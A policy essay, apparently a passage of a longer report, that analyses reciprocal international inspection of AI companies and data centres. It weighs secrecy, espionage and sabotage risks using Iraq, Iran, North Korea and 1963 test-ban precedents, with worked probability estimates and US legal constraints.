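Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown filterability to work for a whole inspection system against a hostile state. His cycle is also an argument rather than a measured effect. Nobody knows whether better analysis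 would help inspectors more than spies, and the answer may differ by type of data.

### How the United States used the UN inspectors in Iraq

Hosts have good reason to worry about inspectors with a second employer. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, relying heavily on experts and intelligence from member governments. Iraq's security services were hiding parts of the weapons programmes, so UNSCOM wanted to listen to their radio traffic. According to TIME, inspectors at first carried scanners from Israeli intelligence around the country in their backpacks.

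At UNSCOM's request, the United States later installed equipment to intercept coded transmissions. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts that concerned weapons and kept the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that information about Saddam Hussein's security services had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes the previous month. American officials replied that Iraq was to blame, because the same institutions guarded both the weapons and the regime.

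Another operation is harder to defend. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts a March 1999 Washington Post report that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment. The technicians had installed the equipment in 1996 to send pictures from monitoring cameras to UNSCOM's office in Baghdad. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units that had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders said they had not known. The Post's report relied on unnamed officials, and the White House and the State Department refused to comment on it directly.

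Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring in October, before these disclosures, but the disclosures made it much harder for the same organisation to resume them. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

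Iraq's behaviour before the disclosures may be more instructive. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research into captured Iraqi records, report that nearly all the obstruction took place at sites connected with Saddam's safety. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. In recorded meetings, his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

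American leaders took the refusals as evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that it had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them. Some of those investigators thought Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he was armed. Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation unsupported. If they are right, Iraq seemed to be hiding banned weapons it did not have because it kept other secrets in the same buildings. An AI company that refused to show a training log could cause the same confusion, since the log might contain evidence of a violation or only the company's best method.

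### Which access rules protect what

Nuclear and chemical inspectors already work under managed access, and most of its rules have an equivalent in AI. Each rule protects some secrets better than others and makes the inspectors' conclusions less certain.

#### Escorts

Escorts keep inspectors on the agreed route, away from whiteboards, open laptops and staff discussing unrelated work. This protects research methods and security arrangements. Escorts only slightly reduce inspectors' certainty about what they find in a data centre, where they mainly look at hardware and can choose the racks themselves. The reduction is much greater at the company, because escorts can warn a department that inspectors are coming, and few employees would report a secret project with an official from their own government listening.

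#### Covered equipment

A cover over a rack can hide an unreleased chip, a new way of connecting machines or a customer's name. But it can also hide a violation. If a host may cover 2% of a hall of 100,000 chips, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the covered chips can perform

2,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations in 30 days

That would hardly matter under a ceiling of 10^26 operations, but it is twice the limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. Inspectors could regain some certainty by measuring the electricity and data that go in and out of the covered racks. They might also insist that the covered racks have no fast connection to one another.

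#### No personal devices

If inspectors leave phones, watches and storage drives at the door and work on the host's computers, using accounts that can't copy files, they have practically no way to take the weights. These restrictions offer the best trade-off between security and access of all the rules, because inspectors seldom need their own copy of the weights.

Inspectors who rely on the host's computers see only what those computers display, and a doctored program could leave a forbidden job out of a list. Hashes of earlier logs would not help if the logs were false from the start. The two sides could buy a batch of ordinary laptops, choose one at random for the inspectors and leave it on the site permanently.

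#### Jointly authenticated instruments

The hidden antennas in Iraq show why a host would want to take an inspector's equipment apart. But the inspector has to know that the host has not altered it. A common approach in arms control research is to make several identical devices and choose at random which ones to use.

Suppose the inspectors bring ten devices. The host picks two at random for installation and dismantles the other eight. If the inspectors have hidden a transmitter in one device, there is an 80% chance that it is among the eight. If they have hidden transmitters in three devices, at least one of those three is certain to be among the eight. Both sides then seal the installed devices and watch them.

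This protects against secret collection if the host can recognise a transmitter. Transmitters are easier to spot in simple electronics than in the most advanced chips, so Harack and colleagues propose building monitoring equipment from older types of chip, which both sides could inspect or even manufacture together, perhaps within months. However, simple instruments measure less and give an ingenious host more room to cheat, so inspectors can be less certain of their findings.

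#### Answers of yes or no

Under the strictest rule, the only information that leaves the site is whether the host complied. Each answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers would reveal at most 1,000 bits, while the weights in the example contain 8 trillion.

Inspectors can learn a specific fact from a few well-chosen yes-or-no questions. If they may ask whether the size of a training run exceeded any number they choose, each answer can halve the range of possible values, and twenty answers can pick out one value from about a million. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

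Answers of this kind could come from a person who has seen everything and may report only a verdict, or from a program. Harack and colleagues favour programs, run in the jointly verified data centre they propose. The inspecting state could keep its tests secret so that the host cannot prepare for them, but the host would then want proof that a test was not collecting something else. Harack and colleagues think that Vaynman and Volpe (*Dual Use Deception*, 2023) and others who considered AI verification politically infeasible overlooked such methods. Another advantage of a program over a human inspector is that the two sides can erase it afterwards, along with everything it has read.

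If a program reports only whether the host complied, the rival government has much less certainty. It cannot see whether the host was far below the limit or just under it, and it cannot follow up a detail that looks odd. A flawed program may wrongly report compliance for years. The program can also apply only the rules written into it, which is acceptable for a ceiling on training compute but much less so for a ban on automated research, where someone has to judge what a piece of work was for.

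#### Delay

A host could also delay inspectors' access to research records by six months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the state of the art would by then be about 2.4 times as efficient, so the records would have lost part of their value. But inspectors would also learn of a violation six months late. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run after the host has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Delay would therefore suit checks on old declarations better than checks on work in progress.

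Together, these rules could protect the weights well. They could also protect research methods if inspectors only had to check chips, electricity and the size of training runs. If inspectors have to read research code and question engineers, most of the rules fail, because the methods are what the inspectors need to examine. A host would then have to rely on erasable programs or on inspectors who report to an organisation that the rival government does not control. Coe and Vaynman think such a third party could in principle remove the trade-off, but they cite UNSCOM as the reason to doubt that it would stay independent.

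### Do rivals have these secrets already?

In AI Frontiers, supporters of Whole-Lab Inspection argue that foreign inspectors "wouldn't represent much of a change from the status quo", because states can already steal what they want. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. Intelligence services can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. On this view, a country that tried to race ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival.

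The argument is sound in theory. Harack and colleagues agree that there would be no trade-off if spies had already revealed everything that inspectors might learn by accident. Whether the argument holds in practice depends on how much of that information spies have already revealed.

Known cases suggest that companies protect their secrets badly. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. According to the charges, he pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop, saved it as new documents, and kept uploading files for about a year. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message system and read staff discussions about the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models.

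The pressure from foreign states is considerable. China-linked hackers carried out more than 58% of the state-sponsored intrusions at technology companies that the security firm CrowdStrike recorded, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how often they obtain anything valuable from an AI developer, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

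Company defences are unlikely to be adequate. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways of improving security at AI companies. They expect self-regulation to provide uneven protection, and judged that only mandatory government standards could defend against hostile states. The United States still relies mainly on voluntary commitments.

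#### Copying a model through its answers

The best-documented losses have come from distillation, which requires no break-in. A developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said Moonshot AI alone had copied from 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and that the companies spread their requests over many accounts and services to avoid detection. The agencies believe the Chinese leadership tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

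TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind and said Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property. Distillation is also common within the industry, where companies often use it on their own models or with permission.

American companies have not been able to stop it. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that companies prevent misuse of their models with "mixed success", because they also want their products to be easy to use. Just Security argues that technical defences will not deter Chinese developers. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI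 secrets* (2026).

This evidence supports AI Frontiers less than it might seem to. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities, but not its weights, training code or failed experiments. It also works only on models that the copier can query, which are usually already released. Inspectors inside a company would see the next model months earlier. And if Chinese companies could easily obtain the weights of American models, they would have less reason to send those models millions of queries. This only hints that the weights are hard to obtain, because an intelligence service might have stolen them without sharing them with companies.

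How much inspectors would add to the risk of losing a secret depends on how likely theft already is. If a rival has a 90% chance of stealing a method within a year and inspectors would raise this to 95%, the host loses little by letting them in. If inspectors would raise the chance from 50% to 95%, they nearly double it. Nobody outside the intelligence services can reliably estimate the chance of theft, and a host's own estimate may be wrong. Speed and completeness also matter, since a stolen method may arrive months late and with parts missing, while an inspector could ask its inventor to explain it.

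Even if rival governments can easily spy on each other's companies, they may still need inspectors, because a company's secrets can leak badly while a rival remains unsure whether promises are being kept. A spy who wants a method has to succeed only once, while a government that wants to be sure nothing forbidden is going on has to look everywhere, all the time. Harack and colleagues add that governments often cannot use what their spies find, because publishing it would reveal the source.

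The argument may also weaken. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against copying American models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. If governments and companies close the leaks, inspectors would have more to reveal than they do today.

### Whether leader and follower lose equally

Equal access would not mean equal losses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leading country has a million chips and methods 2.4 times as efficient as its follower's, which is a lead of about six months. The follower has 300,000 chips. The leader's effective advantage is

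(1,000,000 × 2.4) ÷ 300,000 = 8 times

If each side's inspectors learn all of the other's methods, the leader's advantage falls to 3.3 times. The leader gains from the exchange only if the follower has developed useful methods that the leader lacks. That is quite possible, since a country short of chips has a strong reason to find ways of using fewer.

Daley sees another imbalance, because inspection would alert a follower to the leader's progress. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leader would want to keep that progress quiet, while the follower would want to know about it. Reciprocal monitoring is more attractive when neither side expects a lead to last.

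The follower also has secrets to lose, but it may be hiding weakness, as Britain was in the 1930s. A count of its chips could show how badly export controls have hurt it, or how many chips it has smuggled past them. Inspectors at a Chinese company might find records of the distillation that Chinese officials deny. But several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their main models, so they would lose much less if an inspector took a copy than American companies that sell access to secret weights.

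Inspections also reveal more about a country that is less open to begin with. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States believed its open society put it at a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union could learn a good deal about American forces from public sources. The United States therefore favoured inspection, and the Soviet Union resisted it. A similar difference may exist between the United States and China. Outsiders know less about who owns the chips in China and what the government does with them, so each visit there would reveal more.

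These differences affect which sites each side would be willing to open. Inspections of data centres would reveal few of the leader's methods and would let it count the follower's chips. Inspections of research offices would help the follower more. If the United States remains ahead in methods and China remains more secretive, American negotiators would have reason to offer data centres first, and Chinese negotiators to ask for research offices.

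## Would inspectors make a rival less likely to sabotage the project?

A host may find it worthwhile to expose secrets to inspectors if doing so makes an attack less likely. Supporters of inspection expect that it will, because a government that can see what its rival is building has less reason to fear the worst.

Their argument assumes that AI powers are prepared to sabotage each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any great power to disable a rival's AI project if it sees the project as a bid for lasting dominance, and they hope that knowing this will discourage both sides from making such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of such attacks, from hacking and corrupting models to destroying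 data centres, and says the arrangement would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

A state that can't see what a rival's AI project is doing could attack it unnecessarily. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Each side may also attack early because it expects the other to do so. Inspectors could correct such mistakes. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspection.

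The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls it circular to use threats of sabotage to get inspections started. A state cannot credibly threaten to attack when its rival crosses a line if it needs inspectors to see whether the line has been crossed. It could threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be closer to blackmail. This objection doesn't address whether inspections would reassure anyone once they had begun.

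### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the host is secretly carrying out a forbidden training run. Inspectors would catch such a run 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 5% of innocent hosts. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden run (200 cases) | 160 | 40 |
| No forbidden run (800 cases) | 40 | 760 |
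| Chance of a forbidden run, given the report | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A clean report therefore lowers the rival's suspicion from 20% to 5%, and an alarm raises it to 80%.

If half of all forbidden runs took place at undeclared sites, inspectors would catch only 40% of the total. A clean report would leave a suspicion of 120 ÷ 880, or about 14%. Repeated inspections would help little. Even if they ruled out every forbidden run at the declared sites, the 100 hidden cases would remain alongside 800 innocent ones, so suspicion could not fall below about 11%.

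Whether these reports prevent sabotage depends on how suspicious the rival has to be before it attacks. A nervous rival that attacks at 15% suspicion would attack in all 1,000 cases without inspectors. With inspectors, it would attack only in the 200 cases with an alarm. A patient rival that attacks at 50% suspicion would never attack without inspectors. With them, it would attack in those 200 cases, and the host would be innocent in 40 of them. Inspectors are therefore most useful when the rival is already close to attacking.

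This assumes inspectors do not change what the host does. If the risk of being caught deterred most hosts, and the rival's initial suspicion fell to 5%, a clean report would lower it to about 1%. But more than half of all alarms would then be false, so the two governments would need time and an agreed procedure to investigate an alarm before either acted on it.

### Whether the warning comes in time

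Detection helps only if the rival can still respond before the forbidden project succeeds:

time to notice + time to decide and act < time the project needs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed by a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up rather than six, because before the pause it had learned mostly from the leader's progress. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that began after 24 months would take only 5.74 months. The warning time would roughly halve, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

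In Gan's model, the chance of discovering the project in time is

1 − e^(−m × w)

where m is the average number of findings per month and w is the number of months available. To have an 80% chance within 12 months, inspectors would need an m of about 0.134. After two years, the same inspectors would have only a 54% chance. If the rival also needed two months to respond, that would fall to 39%, about as low as in the example with undeclared sites.

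The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so an agreement that also limited new chips would preserve more warning time. Gan also chose the two countries' gains and losses for illustration. With those values, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter the follower from cheating, but a cautious rival might not be reassured, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

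Researchers disagree about how long a real project would need. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect fully automated AI research to take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the project. They are replying to David Abecassis, who argues that it could take days to weeks. With two weeks available, the inspectors in the example would have about a 6% chance of raising the alarm in time, so their clean reports would give a rival almost no reassurance. Resident inspectors would notice some violations sooner than visiting ones, but they could not shorten the time their government needs to decide.

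MIRI points out that a host could also advance in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. Even if inspectors reported every step accurately, their government might never see an obvious moment to act.

### What rivals infer when inspectors leave

Expelling inspectors stops their reports and also gives rivals evidence about the state's intent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that rejects transparency and protects its project against attack gives its rivals ample confirmation of hostile intent.

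The strength of that evidence depends on how often an honest host would do the same. If half of cheating hosts would expel inspectors but only a tenth of honest ones would, an expulsion raises the suspected chance of cheating from 20% to about 56%. If 40% of honest hosts would also expel them, perhaps because they feared spying or had just been bombed, it rises only to 24%.

Inspectors have left three countries in circumstances that test this reasoning.

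| Departure | How it happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, December 1998 | The UN withdrew them just before air strikes | Four days of strikes, and invasion in 2003 |
| North Korea, December 2002 | The host expelled them | A first nuclear test in 2006, and no attack |
| North Korea, April 2009 | The host expelled them again | A second test within six weeks, and no attack |
| Iran, July 2025 | The host suspended cooperation after air strikes | More strikes in 2026 |

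Obstruction can be a misleading signal, as it was when American leaders took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of banned weapons. In March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of renewed inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

The American government had strongly suspected a violation from the start and had little faith in the inspectors. A government that is 90% sure of a violation, and thinks inspectors would catch it only 40% of the time, is still about 85% sure after a clean report. Inspectors can therefore reassure only a government that already believes they would catch a violation if there were one.

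North Korea's expulsion of inspectors accurately signaled that it was going to build nuclear bombs. IAEA inspectors had been stationed continuously at the Yongbyon nuclear site since 1994, watching a reactor that North Korea had agreed to shut down. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium elsewhere. That December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, then used the plant's spent fuel to make plutonium for bombs. The expulsion gave other governments nearly four years' warning of the first test, but they had no attractive way to act on it, because North Korea could retaliate by shelling Seoul.

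Foreign powers attacked Iraq and Iran, neither of which is known to have had a nuclear weapon, but not North Korea. Three countries are too few to prove a rule, but the ability to retaliate seems to have mattered more than the presence of inspectors. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they may be more likely to sabotage each other's data centres covertly than to bomb them.

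Inspectors might not prevent covert sabotage. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Outside analysts later used the IAEA's centrifuge counts to estimate the damage, so inspections may even have helped the saboteurs judge their success.

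### Why inspection did not protect Iran

Iran is a particularly relevant case because Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors were still working there when Israel attacked in June 2025. They were due that day to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had just declared, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States joined the attack, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

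Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June 2026 the IAEA said that a new US-Iran deal required access for its inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In the quarter before the board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. In early December, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has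 not authorized talks* (2026)).

There are three competing explanations of why inspection did not prevent the attacks. The first is Iran's, which blames the attackers. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while the American president threatens further strikes. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurances that nobody will exploit what inspectors learn. If Iran is right, inspection offers no protection against a rival that wants to attack anyway, and may help it choose targets.

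A second explanation is that inspection had become too weak to reassure anyone. Iran had already rejected experienced inspectors and had cameras removed. After the first strikes, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, but its access was so limited that this was weak evidence that no such effort existed. Western governments still blame Iran for the lack of access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning.

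The third explanation is that inspectors did their job and found something alarming. By the IAEA's figures, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In significant quantities of 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly one bomb each, this is

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

Iran could probably have enriched enough of this to weapons grade for a first bomb within days or weeks. Even perfect inspectors would have given little warning, so a rival that waited for proof of a bomb might have acted too late.

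These explanations could all be true. The third is the best explanation of why accurate reports failed to calm Israel, though Israel also had military reasons to attack in 2025, since it had weakened Iran's air defences and allies the year before. The earlier nuclear deal somewhat supports the case for inspection. Between 2016 and 2018 Iran accepted very extensive inspections, and there was no known attack on its enrichment plants. But the deal also kept Iran's uranium stock small and far below weapons grade, so it is hard to tell whether the inspections or the limits prevented an attack.

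The attacks also left the attackers less certain about what Iran has. Nobody outside the country has verified its highly enriched uranium since June 2025, although the IAEA would normally check such material every month. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. An attack on a declared data centre could have a similar effect if the host expelled the inspectors and moved its surviving chips somewhere secret.

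### When a true report provokes

Inspectors might also confirm that the host has broken no rule and is far ahead. Such a report could give the rival a reason to attack while it still can.

The political scientist Robert Powell showed that a coming shift in power can cause war even if both sides know all the facts. Suppose a follower could attack now and expect to end up with 40% of whatever the two countries are disputing, after subtracting its losses from fighting. If the leader completes its AI project, the follower expects to be left with 10%. The leader can promise it 40%, but nothing would force a much stronger leader to keep that promise later. Inspectors could confirm every fact about the project without making the promise more believable.

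In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think the United States could more easily reassure adversaries who are unsure whether AI can give one country decisive power, whether the United States is about to get that power, or whether it would use it to threaten their survival. Inspectors who found a very advanced project could remove the second doubt and so make reassurance harder. Even a sincere promise of restraint might not help, because a later American government could break it.

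A report on capabilities may also speed up the race without provoking an attack. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety to win when they discover they are close. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly predicts that a leader will put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy human-level AI for a long time. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game, but the result suggests that a report showing a wide gap can make the follower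 take more risks even if it makes the leader more careful.

The two sides could reduce this danger by having inspectors report only whether the host complied, not how advanced its models are. But a finding of compliance would reassure the follower only if the rules stopped the leader from gaining decisive power. Daley considers a weaker bargain, in which both countries declare their large training runs but may continue them. He thinks this would make surprises less harmful without requiring either side to accept limits. But if the follower believed that the next declared run would leave it permanently dominated, it would learn from the declaration how long it had left to attack.

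## What would hosting cost politically, and which form could governments accept?

In April 1963 the United States and Britain were close to agreeing with the Soviet Union on a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Western governments were asking for seven. President Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told him in a joint letter that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve". The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces the letter. Khrushchev withdrew his offer on 15 July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the treaty the three governments signed in August left underground tests legal.

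### Three inspections or seven

The inspectors would have visited places where instruments had picked up a tremor that could have been an earthquake or a secret test. William Foster, head of the American disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 such tremors a year in the Soviet Union. He thought American intelligence could explain as many as half of them, as John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded in the *Memorandum for the File* (1963) that the State Department later published. That would leave about 25. If inspectors picked among those at random and always recognised a test, their chances would have been:

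| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Soviet offer) | 12% | 58% |
| 7 (Western demand in April 1963) | 28% | 90% |
| 10 (American policy in early February 1963) | 40% | 97% |
| 20 (American demand in 1960) | 80% | 100% |

American scientists thought they needed roughly six tests to turn one new design into a usable weapon. Three inspections would more likely than not have exposed a series of six, but even seven would probably have missed a single test. Seismologists could not say which of these risks was acceptable, so Daley calls both inspection numbers political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate.

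The negotiators' behaviour supports him. Foster told McCone that six inspections would be acceptable, although his government's policy was still ten. The Soviet offer changed too. According to TIME, Moscow proposed three inspections in 1960 and withdrew them in 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". It offered two or three again in late 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had talked with a Soviet diplomat without an interpreter, and Khrushchev believed that Dean had suggested two to four. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean remembered saying eight to ten.

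Khrushchev also disagreed with Kennedy and Macmillan about what to settle first. He wanted to fix the number of inspections and thought the rest would be easy. Kennedy and Macmillan did not expect to agree on a number until they knew how inspectors would work. They mentioned one possible solution, a quota covering several years, which would let a government save inspections for a suspicious year.

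AI negotiators would face the same kind of choice. Inspectors who check 298 racks have a 95% chance of detecting tampering if the host has altered 1% of all its racks, but only a 26% chance if it has altered 0.1%. Engineers can calculate these odds, but each government has to decide whether 26% is enough.

### Opponents at home

Some governments object to inspections regardless of the number. Khrushchev said that Western plans would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He also rejected a single administrator for the monitoring system and wanted a body of three to head it. Either side could raise the same objection to an AI inspectorate with one neutral director.

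Kennedy had opponents too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department had wanted to resume testing since he took office. McCone complained that a treaty would stop the United States from improving its weapons without guaranteeing that the Soviet Union stopped too. Kennedy worried about the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, and included several senators in the delegation he sent to Moscow for the signing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In 1999, only 48 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which included on-site inspections and a worldwide network of sensors. Many opponents argued that nobody could verify it.

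Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how such arguments worked in the debate over a nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity, but only if it had suitable rock, dug the cavity unnoticed, and had some luck. Both sides made correct technical claims about this. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of undetected cheating as disqualifying, while supporters emphasised how difficult the trick would be.

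Critics of an AI agreement could cite each published method of disguising training as inference, or of splitting a run among many small sites, as proof that inspection is useless. Some of these objections are valid, but others would be what Daley calls killer amendments, technical-sounding demands meant to sink the agreement. Senators without technical training would have trouble telling the two kinds apart.

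Security agencies would probably object for a different reason. They run secret AI projects and might fear that inspectors, or the chip counts inspectors collect, would reveal those projects. Their Chinese counterparts presumably feel the same, though outsiders would see less of the argument. In both countries, the people who lost something by hosting would know exactly what it was, while the benefit, an attack or a race that never happens, would be much harder to show to a legislature.

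### What American search law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects property owners from unreasonable searches, which matters less when the government opens its own sites. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew this distinction when it criticised plans to enforce the ban on biological weapons. It saw few constitutional difficulties with inspections of government-owned missile sites, but many with inspections of private companies. Nearly all of America's frontier AI falls into the second category because private companies run it.

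The closest precedent is the U.S. law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials must first ask the owner to consent to an inspection, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the officials have to go to a judge.

- For a routine inspection, they need an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if they show that the plant falls under the treaty and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. They don't need evidence of a violation.
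- For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) defended this system before the law passed. It relied partly on the Supreme Court's view that companies in closely regulated industries can expect less privacy, and chemical plants were already subject to several environmental laws. It also predicted few refusals, because the chemical industry strongly supported the treaty.

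The department was less sure about undeclared sites, most of which would fall outside the regulated industry. Officials would need a criminal warrant to inspect these sites, and sometimes they would lack the evidence to get one. Without a warrant, the inspection would not take place. The United States would still be complying with the treaty, which allows a host to take its constitutional obligations into account, but this would do little to reassure a rival that had just accused it of cheating.

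AI companies are not yet closely regulated in this sense. If Congress required licences for large training runs or large data centres, courts would have more reason to treat AI facilities like chemical plants, and each owner would know in advance that inspectors might come. A domestic licensing law may therefore have to come before foreign inspection, or at least alongside it.

Resident inspectors would fit this system poorly. A chemical warrant must state the earliest start and latest end of the inspection, and for many plants the law bars a warrant for a third routine inspection in the same year. An inspector who stays for years would need standing permission. Congress could make that permission a condition of a licence, or the government could ask for it in its contracts, which would probably persuade the large cloud companies. At Magna, Hercules was a military supplier and had good reasons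 to cooperate.

The law also excludes research, personnel and pricing data unless the treaty requires them. A similar rule could work for inspectors in a data centre, who mainly need to see hardware and electricity, but not for inspectors at a company, who would come to read research data. The ban on sending samples from American chemical plants to laboratories abroad would transfer better. An AI agreement could likewise keep weights and logs in the host country.

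The US president's power to refuse inspections on national security grounds would weaken AI inspections more than it has weakened chemical weapons inspections. Few chemical plants matter to national security, but a president could plausibly claim that every leading AI company does. China would expect the same right to refuse. Capping the number of chips at sites closed to inspectors would limit the damage, especially if the US and China listed those sites in advance.

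In China, a company is less likely to take the government to court over an inspection, but secrecy laws would be an obstacle. The Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval. The counter-espionage law, which the government widened in 2023, covers any document or data that bears on national security. Staff would need an explicit exemption to answer an American inspector's questions.

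### Why the leader has less reason to agree

Even a government that could overcome these obstacles has to want the agreement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that winning the AI race is worth 100 to either country and that the leader has a 70% chance of winning. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the race ends in a disaster which leaves both with nothing. The race is then worth:

leader: 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56

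follower: 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24

An agreement that avoids the disaster and gives each side 50 would more than double what the follower can expect from racing, but would leave the leader 6 worse off. The leader would accept it only if it thought the risk of disaster was above about 29%, or its own chance of winning was below about 63%. Both countries would prefer an agreement that gave 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower over racing, but the follower would have to accept a lasting disadvantage.

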